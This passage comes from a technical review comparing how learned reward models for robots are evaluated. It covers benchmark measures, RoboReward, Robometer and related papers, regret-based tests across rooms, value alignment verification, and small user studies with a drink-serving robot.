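The general-purpose models date from 2025, so the table doesn't show how their successors would perform. The models also rank differently in the two columns. RoboReward 4B, the smaller of the team's two models, scores below both OpenAI models on the whole benchmark but above both on RoboArena, where the failures are real.

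The results split in a similar way when the researchers train the smaller model without manufactured failures. Its error on the whole benchmark rises from 0.845 to 1.450, but its error on RoboArena falls slightly, from 0.806 to 0.797. They conclude that RoboArena, which uses a single type of robot, is too narrow to teach a general model. That is plausible, but the failures in the rest of the benchmark were made by the same relabelling and cutting as those in the training data. Training on manufactured failures may therefore help partly because the model learns to recognise that kind of failure.

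The labelling process may also have favoured GPT-5 mini, which came second, ahead of the larger GPT-5. GPT-5 mini first discarded examples whose label it judged wrong. One person then accepted or rejected each remaining test example, with GPT-5 mini's reasoning on the screen.

Liang and colleagues recorded their own test videos at three universities, with failed and mediocre attempts as well as successes. They report 976 videos in the text, but the counts in their data table add up to 571.

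### Models that the measures rank differently

Liang and colleagues' results contain real cases of the clock problem. RoboFAC is a collection of robot failures and corrections, and LIBERO-90 is a set of simulated household tasks. On each, the researchers compared several models, including these pairs:

| Test | Reward model | Value-order correlation | Policy-ranking correlation | Success-failure gap |
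|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFAC | general model, retrained on RoboFAC | **0.727** | 0.102 | 0.008 |
| RoboFAC | Robometer, not retrained | 0.652 | **0.436** | **0.141** |
| LIBERO-90 | trained on progress only | **0.96** | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| LIBERO-90 | trained on progress and comparisons | 0.90 | **0.74** | **0.22** |

The higher value in each pair is in bold. In both pairs, value-order correlation is higher for the model that is worse at telling good attempts from bad ones. The retrained general model does little more than track elapsed time, since its score rises through successful videos but ends only 0.008 higher for a success than for a failure.

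The researchers made the comparisons in the last row using only successful videos, for example by playing part of a video backwards or pairing a video with the wrong instruction. When they added real failures, the policy-ranking correlation on LIBERO-90 rose to 0.92 and the gap to 0.46.

On the Robometer team's own recordings, Robometer reached a value-order correlation of 0.94 and a policy-ranking correlation of 0.64. RoboReward 4B, the next best model at ranking policies, reached 0.88 and 0.50. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the RoboReward models were trained to judge whole attempts but here had to score single frames. Their five-level scale also produces more ties, and tau-a counts every tie against the model.

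RoboReward 8B has a much lower error than RoboReward 4B on their own benchmark, but it shows no such advantage in ranking policies on these recordings. Its policy-ranking correlation is 0.47, compared with 0.50 for 4B, a difference small enough to be noise.

In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 mini to score robot videos one at a time and also to compare them in pairs. In about 20% of the pairs, the scores put the two videos in the opposite order from the direct comparison. A model trained on both kinds of label therefore gets contradictory labels for those pairs.

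Wang and colleagues' remedy is to treat the comparisons as correct and change the scores as little as possible until none contradicts them. If one video has a score of 3 and another 2, but the comparison favours the second, both scores become the average, 2.5, which rounds to 3. They prove that before rounding, this can't increase the total squared error if the comparisons match the true order. If a comparison is wrong, the change can make a correct score wrong. The absence of reversals is also weak evidence of accuracy by itself, because a model that gives every video a 3 has no reversals.

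They tested the result on 7,030 human-annotated examples, some of which concern answers to questions about a video instead of the robot's performance. These are the results for performance alone, with the published scores converted back to errors on the 1-to-5 scale:

| Reward model | Error against labels | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | **0.88** | 60.9% |
| RoboReward 4B | 1.03 | 58.3% |
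| TrustRoboReward 4B | 0.96 | **83.2%** |
| GPT-5 mini | 1.00 | 82.4% |

RoboReward 8B has the lowest error but is far behind two of the others at picking the better video. It never trained on comparisons, so its low accuracy may reflect an unfamiliar task more than a poor reward. Averaging over both kinds of example, Wang and colleagues find that TrustRoboReward's scores and comparisons agree 71.9% of the time, against 57.3% for RoboReward 4B, but more than a quarter still conflict. A robot that trains on the scores never sees the comparisons, so the 83.2% accuracy at picking the better video doesn't measure the quality of the robot's reward.

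Wang and colleagues also compared the models with human preference ratings on 1,000 test examples. TrustRoboReward's comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.55 with these ratings, while its scores had a correlation of only 0.42. Comparisons matched the ratings better than scores did for all the models, which supports the decision to trust the comparisons.

### Robots trained on the scores

Older experiments gave reason to doubt offline scores. In 2022, researchers who learned a reward from videos of people found that its scores on human data did not predict how well robots performed using it. In a 2023 manipulation experiment, a policy scored high on a learned reward while its true success rate stayed near zero.

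*RoboReward* found a strong correlation (0.83) between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of robots trained with it. The paper compared an untrained model with versions of the same model from different stages of its training. It measured each version's error on held-out videos, then used each version to train robots on three simulated tasks. Because the versions ranged from untrained to fully trained, the experiment doesn't show that the error can distinguish between two good models.

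The team also trained a real arm on two tasks and measured its success in 20 trials:

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The model with the lower benchmark error produced the better robot both times, but with only two models to compare, this could easily be luck. On the first task, the 25-percentage-point gap between RoboReward 8B and the person is five trials.

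Liang and colleagues checked their measures by training simulated robots on two LIBERO-90 tasks, with five random seeds each. Robots learned fastest with the reward model whose training data included failures. This model also scored best on value-order correlation, policy-ranking correlation and the gap, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the three to trust when they disagree.

They then trained a real arm to take a bowl out of a dish rack. Its success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward 4B. On a two-stage task, the success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward 4B. According to Liang and colleagues, RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which is a milder form of the 2023 problem. The reward models were also used to detect when an attempt had succeeded and should end.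 Robometer has a separate output for this, which none of the five measures tests.

In their downstream test, Wang and colleagues used the reward models to improve a system that generates video of a robot from a starting image and an instruction. They didn't train a robot. Three annotators preferred the videos produced with TrustRoboReward in about 69% of 68 comparisons. This shows that people found the generated videos better, but a video of a grasp can look convincing even if the grip would be too weak to hold the object.

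Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dream2Reward* that part of the problem is scoring by progress. Once a robot has spilled a drink, the scene matches no stage of a successful video, and a progress score may stay high. Their model instead predicts how the scene would change over the next moment in a successful attempt, then compares the actual change with the prediction in direction and size. An exact match scores 1, a change in the right direction but twice the predicted size scores 0.35, no change scores about −0.3, and the exact opposite scores −1. They report that trained policies exploit this reward less than progress-based rewards.

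Value-order correlation would be a poor test of this design. On a flawless video the reward is 1 at every step, and a constant has no correlation with time. To get a correlation, a researcher would have to use the running total of the rewards, which would rise by 1 at every step.

### Inspecting the reward directly

Researchers can also try to find out what a reward model responds to. A saliency map marks the parts of an image where a small change would alter the score most. For "pull the drawer out", the front edge of the drawer should stand out. If only the gripper stands out, the model may be rewarding the approach to the handle. If the model only counted frames, the map would be blank. The map shows where the model is sensitive but not what score it gives, so the handle can be bright whether the score is right or wrong.

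Altering the instruction or the video tests the conclusion more directly. Liang and colleagues showed their model videos of several tasks and paired each video with every instruction. A good model gives high scores only to the matching pairs, whereas a model that only tracks elapsed time gives every pair the same score. Playing part of a video backwards is another test, because the score should fall as the robot undoes its work. Liang and colleagues also use both alterations in training, and leaving out the reversed videos lowered the policy-ranking correlation on their own recordings from 0.64 to 0.48. A model trained on an alteration may pass that test but still fail on a kind of mistake absent from its training data.

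A vision-language model can also describe the video it scores. *RoboReward* asked Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 for a description after it had given 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the drawer stayed closed. The model named the objects on the table correctly, but then described fingers closing around the handle and the arm dragging the box. In another video the drawer opened, but the model gave the attempt a 2, and its description ended with the gripper about to grasp the handle. *RoboReward* infers that the model fills in a typical sequence of events from partial evidence and misses late events. The descriptions fit the wrong scores, but they came from a separate prompt, so they don't prove that the same mistakes caused the scores.

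## Choosing test situations and testing with real users

After choosing a measure, a researcher has to decide which situations to test and whether simulated users can replace real ones. Either decision can change which reward estimate scores best.

### Averaging over several rooms

The usual remedy for a score that depends on one room is to test in several. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest this for regret and relative reward, and it exposes errors that don't appear in the training room. If we test the tray robot's estimate B only in room 1, we see no regret, but a second test in room 2 reveals the loss of 10.

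The average still depends on the share of deliveries in each room. As calculated earlier, A and B tie when about 68% of deliveries are in room 1. B is better above that share and A below it.

A researcher who knows the right mix can still rank A and B wrongly by chance. Suppose 60% of deliveries take place in room 1, so that A is better, with an average regret of 2.88 against 4 for B. In a test of five random deliveries, B has the lower average regret if at least four are in room 1, and the probability of this is 34%. The probability of a wrong ranking is still 25% with 20 deliveries and about 6% with 100.

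Testing behaviour in rare rooms requires even larger samples. A and C lead to the same routes in rooms 1 and 2, so no combination of tests in those rooms can distinguish them. In a third room, where a one-metre detour avoids ten seconds close to people, the robot takes the detour under A but goes straight through under C, with a regret of 7.4. If 5% of deliveries take place in that room, a random sample of ten deliveries has a 60% chance of including none from it.

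The number of situations a test needs also depends on how similar they are. In their 2020 paper on maximum regret, Wilde and colleagues drew 40 random users of a driving simulator and 200 estimates of each user's weights. They scored every estimate in one training scene and in five test scenes, which differed in the starting state of the other car. Relative regret in training correlated with relative regret in testing at 0.92, while the correlation for weight error was only 0.28. With additional features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27.

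The 0.92 is much higher than the 0.48 that Wilde and Alonso-Mora later found with the same simulator. Part of the gap may be because the 2020 paper allowed negative weights, so some simulated users wanted the car not to follow the road. An estimate that gets such a preference wrong probably does badly in every scene.

Wilde and colleagues also tested a mobile robot on a map with 18 marked areas, each with its own penalty or reward. Neither training error predicted the regret for other start and goal points. Each weight applied to a single area, so learning the right route between two points taught the robot too little about the rest of the map. Testing many more trips would give a more reliable average, but that average would mostly show that the robot had not yet learned enough.

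### Searching for the worst room

A researcher can choose test instances by searching for ones where the robot does badly, rather than by sampling. Wilde and Alonso-Mora propose this as future work. They argue that it could bound the error in any test instance, which would partly address the limitation shown by their Theorem 2, that a good training score gives no guarantee about other instances.

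For the tray robot, we can do the search by hand. Take all rooms with two routes in which the long route adds at most 30 metres and saves at most 15 seconds close to people. Rooms 1 and 2 both belong to this family. These are the worst cases for the three estimates:

| Estimate | Extra metres | Seconds saved | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.25 | 15 | **5.25** |
| B | 30 | 8.75 | 11 |
| C | almost 0 | 15 | 12 |

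The search separates A from C, which tests in rooms 1 and 2 could not do, and it doesn't require knowing how often each room occurs. But we have to decide which rooms are possible. If no detour adds more than 12 metres, B's worst regret falls to 4.4 while A's stays at 5.25, so B becomes the safer choice. For a robot that only works in room 1, B is better regardless of the results in the worst room.

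The calculation is easy here because two numbers describe each room. In a simulator with many movable obstacles, a search can miss the worst arrangement. Any failure it finds is real, but a search that finds none gives no bound, and the robot may still fail somewhere.

### Adjusting the estimate after learning

Wilde and Alonso-Mora also propose changing the estimate. Many different weights produce the same behaviour in training, so they suggest looking for weights that earn as much reward in training as the original estimate and have the best possible worst case in the test instance.

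Suppose the tray robot has learned B in room 1. Every estimate with w₂/w₁ above 0.8 produces the long route there, so neither the robot's route nor the user's choice of the same route is a reason to prefer B's ratio of 3.43 to a ratio of 2. In room 2, as calculated earlier, the worst possible regret over the remaining weights is 10 for the short route and 12.2 for the long route. The short route is therefore the cautious choice, and the robot takes it only if its ratio is below 3. If the robot lowers its ratio to 2, it takes the user's favourite route in both rooms.

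The adjustment works because this user's true ratio happens to be 1.33. For a user with a ratio of 5, B would have been right in room 2 and the adjusted weights would have been wrong. The method limits the largest loss but provides no new information about the person, and it can only be used when the test room is known in advance. Wilde and Alonso-Mora report no experiments with it.

### A driving test for robots

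Sometimes we only need to know whether a robot is good enough. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) describes a test for this that works like a driving test, with a short set of questions that a tester can give to any robot. A robot counts as aligned to within ε if, starting from any state, the reward it earns under the person's reward function is within ε of the best possible. With ε = 0, it has to behave optimally in every state. The ideal test is the shortest one that passes only a small share of misaligned robots and fails only a small share of aligned ones.

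Their exact results depend on two assumptions: the robot always acts optimally for its own reward function, and that function is a weighted sum of the same features as the person's. In the simplest version, the tester also knows the person's weights.

The tester goes through every state and compares the best action with each worse one. The robot's weights w′ must favour the best action every time:

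w′ · [Φ(best action) − Φ(worse action)] > 0

Φ is the list of feature totals the robot can expect if it takes that action and then does what is best for the person. The inequality has to be strict because a reward of zero everywhere would satisfy "≥", and a robot with that reward could do anything. Most of the inequalities follow from others, and a standard optimisation method removes the redundant ones.

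For the tray robot, room 1 requires w₂/w₁ to be above 0.8 and room 2 requires it to be below 3. Room 3 requires a ratio above 0.1, which room 1 already guarantees, so the test only needs to check which route the robot prefers in rooms 1 and 2. A and C fail in room 1, and B fails in room 2. An estimate with a ratio of 2 has an alignment of only 0.98, but it passes because its error doesn't change the route in any of the three rooms. It would fail in a room where a detour added 1.5 metres for each second saved, so the result holds only for the rooms the tester included.

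These guarantees apply if the tester can ask for the robot's weights, its rewards or values in particular states, or its preference between two trajectories. Brown and colleagues prove that if the tester can only watch what the robot does, no finite number of observations can establish exact alignment, because the robot might be acting at random. A tray robot that chooses by tossing a coin passes the two-room test a quarter of the time. If the test is repeated ten times in each room, the robot still has about a one in a million chance of passing every time.

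For robots that the tester can only watch, they tried three shortcuts that pick a limited set of states and check the robot's action in each. They tested these in random grid worlds on robots with randomly drawn rewards. A method borrowed from machine teaching, which looks for the most informative demonstrations, was almost always right. A method based on the inequalities above needed fewer checks but let more bad robots pass. The third method checked the states where a typical action is much worse than the best one. Many of its checks were redundant, and their number grew with the size of the grid even when the reward function was no more complicated.

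Brown and colleagues also prove that, if the tester can build any environment, two are enough to verify approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and the same reward for each state. In both test environments, the robot can stay in its current state forever or take a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst one.

Suppose the person's rewards are rescaled so that the worst state has 0 and the best has 1, and one state has a reward of 0.6. In each of two test environments, the robot can stay in that state or gamble on reaching the best state at the risk of ending up in the worst. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 1, it should stay if the chance of reaching the best state is 55% and gamble if the chance is 65%. If it chooses correctly both times, its own rescaled reward for the state lies between 0.55 and 0.65. If its rewards for all states are this close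 to the person's, its total loss cannot exceed 1 in any environment.

The result is hard to apply in practice because each of the two queries requires the robot's decision in every state. A robot with a million states would have to report two million decisions. Nobody can build a real kitchen in which a robot jumps at random to the best or worst possible situation, so the test would have to run in simulation or as a series of hypothetical questions.

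### Testing the driving test

Most people can't state their reward weights, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from comparisons. A person says which of two trajectories they prefer, for a series of pairs, and the program keeps the pairs that are not redundant and that differ by at least ε in estimated reward. A robot passes if it gives the same answers as the person.

The best tests were 100% accurate with a simulated person in a driving simulator. One of them needed only six of the 100 questions the person had answered. Accuracy hardly improved beyond 50 answers.

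However, the researchers decided whether a candidate reward was truly aligned by testing it on the full set of suitable questions, drawn from more than 1,000. The experiment therefore shows that a short questionnaire can replace a long one, but not how a car that passes will drive. Brown and colleagues point out that such questions can be too strict, since many compare two poor trajectories. A robot can get these wrong and still behave perfectly, because it would never choose either trajectory.

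They also ran a pilot in which they supplied the human answers themselves. The best accuracy was 72%, on a set of candidates chosen to be roughly half aligned and half misaligned, so guessing would have scored about 50%. They labeled each candidate by planning one trajectory with it and judging whether that trajectory looked reasonable. They call this "unjustified", because a reward can look fine on one trajectory and be wrong in states that a car driving sensibly rarely reaches.

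### Asking questions that suit the measure

The choice of measure can also guide which questions the robot asks as it learns. If a researcher will judge the robot by its regret, it makes sense for the robot to ask the questions that reduce regret fastest, even if other questions would reveal more about the reward function's weights.

Maximum-regret learning, from the 2020 paper by Wilde and colleagues, does this by imagining pairs of possible users. Let P be the best path for a user with weights w_P, and Q the best path for a user with weights w_Q. The robot scores the pair by

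probability of w_P × probability of w_Q × [cost of P to user Q / cost of Q to user Q + cost of Q to user P / cost of P to user P]

It then shows the real user the pair of paths with the highest score. Room 1 has only one pair of routes, but it still illustrates what the formula favours. If the two possible users have the weights B and C, the ratios are 2.97 and 2.5, and the bracket equals 5.47. If they have the weights w* and A, the ratios are 1.4 and 1.04, and the bracket equals 2.44. These two users also want different routes, but neither would mind the wrong one as much.

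Wilde and colleagues compared maximum regret with information gain, which chooses questions to reduce uncertainty about the weights. They ran each method 200 times with ten questions per run. In the basic driving task, information gain found more accurate weights, but the two methods produced about equally good paths. With more features, three quarters of the maximum regret runs were close to zero regret after eight questions. The information gain runs had a median regret of about 5% after ten questions, and some were as high as 20%.

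The two methods differed most in the test with the mobile robot and its 18 marked areas. With maximum regret, nearly every run had found the best path after five questions, while information gain still had an average excess cost of about 15% after eight. Both methods learned the weights equally badly. But the planner had only 5 to 32 candidate paths for each trip, and five error-free answers are enough to single out one path among 32. Success on one trip also did not predict success on another. Maximum regret found the right path quickly because its questions targeted only that path, which helps only if the robot keeps making the same trip.

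Its questions were also easier to answer. In the basic driving task, the simulated user had a 94% chance of naming the better path, compared with 84% for information gain. This follows from the choice model, in which answers are more reliable when the paths differ more in cost. Wilde and colleagues left testing with people to future work.

Ellis and colleagues object that maximum regret needs a planner that can find the best trajectory for any weights, and that regret isn't the only thing a designer might care about. In their generalised method, the designer supplies a function f that measures how similar two rewards are. For each possible question Q, the robot computes

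Σ over answers q: P(q) × average of f(w, w′) if the answer is q

where w and w′ are two weight vectors drawn at random from those that would still be plausible after that answer. It asks the question with the highest total. Once all the plausible weights are alike according to f, there is nothing more to learn, however different the numbers look.

The designer can compute f on trajectories from the place where the robot will work, even if the questions come from somewhere else. Suppose the tray robot will only work in room 2, where it needs to know whether the user would accept three extra metres to save a second. Ratios of 0.5 and 2 lead to the same route there, so a suitable f treats them as identical, and the robot won't ask questions to tell them apart, as it would if it chose questions by information gain.

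Ellis and colleagues tried three versions of f. The first checks how well each reward predicts the choices the other would make, the second uses the EPIC distance, and the third turns each reward into a list of probabilities over a set of trajectories and compares the lists. In the synthetic transfer experiment described earlier, which used 50 simulated users, the first and third versions both beat information gain, and each came first by its own measure. They could not use EPIC there because the synthetic trajectories had no individual steps.

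In the feeding experiment, the robot learned the right spoon position with one arm and then switched to another. Across 100 runs, all three versions beat information gain on all three measures.

The results support choosing questions with the final use in mind, but part of the new methods' advantage probably comes from using trajectories from the deployment domain, which information gain could not do. In an experiment on written comments, the prediction version beat the probability version even on the probability version's own measure. This is an exception to the rule that one should optimise the measure one intends to report.

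Both papers report their main successes on the kind of measure their methods are designed to improve. Wilde and colleagues also report the weight error, on which maximum regret did no better than information gain. Ellis and colleagues also score each version on the other versions' measures, but all of these are predictive measures or reward distances. They could easily have added regret for the feeding task. The true reward there is minus the distance between the spoon and the correct position, so the regret is how far from that position the robot would hold the spoon.

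### People who trained a drink-serving robot

All the answers in those experiments came from programs. Wilde and colleagues tested their slider method in two studies, with 18 and 14 people. Because of the pandemic, everyone took part online and watched videos of a real Fetch, a one-armed mobile robot, serving a drink.

Participants first read the instructions, passed a short quiz and filled in a form about five aspects of the task: which of three drinks they wanted, which way a pan in front of the robot should point, whether the drink should pass behind or over the pan, how high the arm should go, and how fast. The form was meant to encourage consistent answers. Participants then answered ten questions for each learning method. After each set, they saw the trajectory with the highest learned reward out of 120, and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that it matched their preferences.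 They also answered ten random slider questions that the researchers kept for validation.

The first study compared three methods: choices between random pairs, slider answers about random pairs, and slider answers about pairs selected by information gain. The second compared choices with slider answers and selected pairs by information gain for both.

| Comparison | Log-likelihood of held-out answers | Rating of the learned trajectory |
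|---|---|---|
| Slider or choice, random questions | slider better (p < 0.001) | choice slightly higher, not significant |
| Slider or choice, information gain | slider better (p < 0.001) | slider slightly higher, not significant |
| Information gain or random, slider | information gain better (p < 0.001) | information gain higher (p ≈ 0.05) |

The slider did clearly better on the predictive measure, but the people who watched the robot did not favour it. They also found making choices easier than using the slider (p < 0.01), and their ratings of how well each format let them express themselves did not differ significantly.

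There are several possible reasons for the disagreement. The validation answers in this analysis all came from sliders, which favors a model trained on sliders because it has seen how far a particular person tends to move one. A better estimate may also lead to the same trajectory as a worse one, especially with only 120 to choose from. Wilde and colleagues compare the result to their simulation, where the relative reward was already 0.97 with choices, so sliders could raise it only to 1.

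The studies were also small. If the differences between each person's two ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the average difference must be at least about 0.8 points for a study with 14 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is a large difference on a five-point scale. The ratings therefore don't show that the two methods work equally well, since the slider could have an advantage too small for these studies to detect reliably.

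The mini-golf study by Bıyık and colleagues had the opposite pattern. Two methods predicted people's choices equally well, but participants rated one method's final shots higher on average.

### How the simulated users differed from the real ones

The slider experiments also allow a limited comparison between simulated and real users. Both versions assume that a person has an exact position in mind, between −1 and 1, and adds random noise to it. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 in the main simulation. Wilde and colleagues set it to 0.35 for the user studies, based on pilot trials with people.

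Suppose someone mildly prefers the first trajectory and means to put the slider at 0.3 on its side. The chance that they put it on the other side is 0.02% with the simulated noise, but 16% with the noise estimated from people. Wilde and colleagues ran additional simulations with more noise, but they suspect that the high estimate means the model is wrong. If so, adding more random noise to a simulated user would not reproduce people's errors, because random errors cancel out over many questions, unlike systematic ones.

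Noise also makes the predictive scores harder to interpret. If the model's noise level is high, it gives every slider position a moderate probability, so a bad prediction lowers the score only slightly. Log-likelihoods from a noisy group of people therefore can't be compared directly with those from a careful group.

### What a rating leaves out

Participants can only rate what they see the robot do. In the slider studies, they saw one trajectory per method, in the same scene as the training questions. A tray robot's user who watches B in room 1 would give it the top rating without knowing that it takes the unwanted 40-metre route in room 2. In the earlier study where people taught an arm to reach past a block, the arm gave up on its goal in a test scene where the block was closer than in training.

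Researchers could use a planner to choose several scenes to show people. If A and B produce the same route in a room, a video of that room can't help anyone choose between them. Videos from rooms 1 and 2 would show both errors. The researchers would then have to weight the ratings by how often each room occurs, since scenes selected for disagreement are not typical.

Ratings also record an opinion at one moment. The slider participants had just written down their preferences and then answered questions about them, so their preferences were probably clearer and more stable than those of someone who has never thought about them. People may also want different things at different times. If the tray robot's user is in a hurry and accepts only half a metre of detour per second saved, the short route becomes the right one in room 1, and A becomes better than B. A rating given when the user was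 not in a hurry would not reflect this change, and neither would a regret computed with a fixed w*.

A robot may also disturb people other than the user who rates it. The user may be waiting at the table while the tray robot spends its 15 seconds close to somebody else. A fair evaluation would ask that person too, but it is harder to decide how to combine the two answers. This is a practical problem for robots that move among strangers, and *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) describes evaluating social compliance in robot navigation as an unsolved problem.
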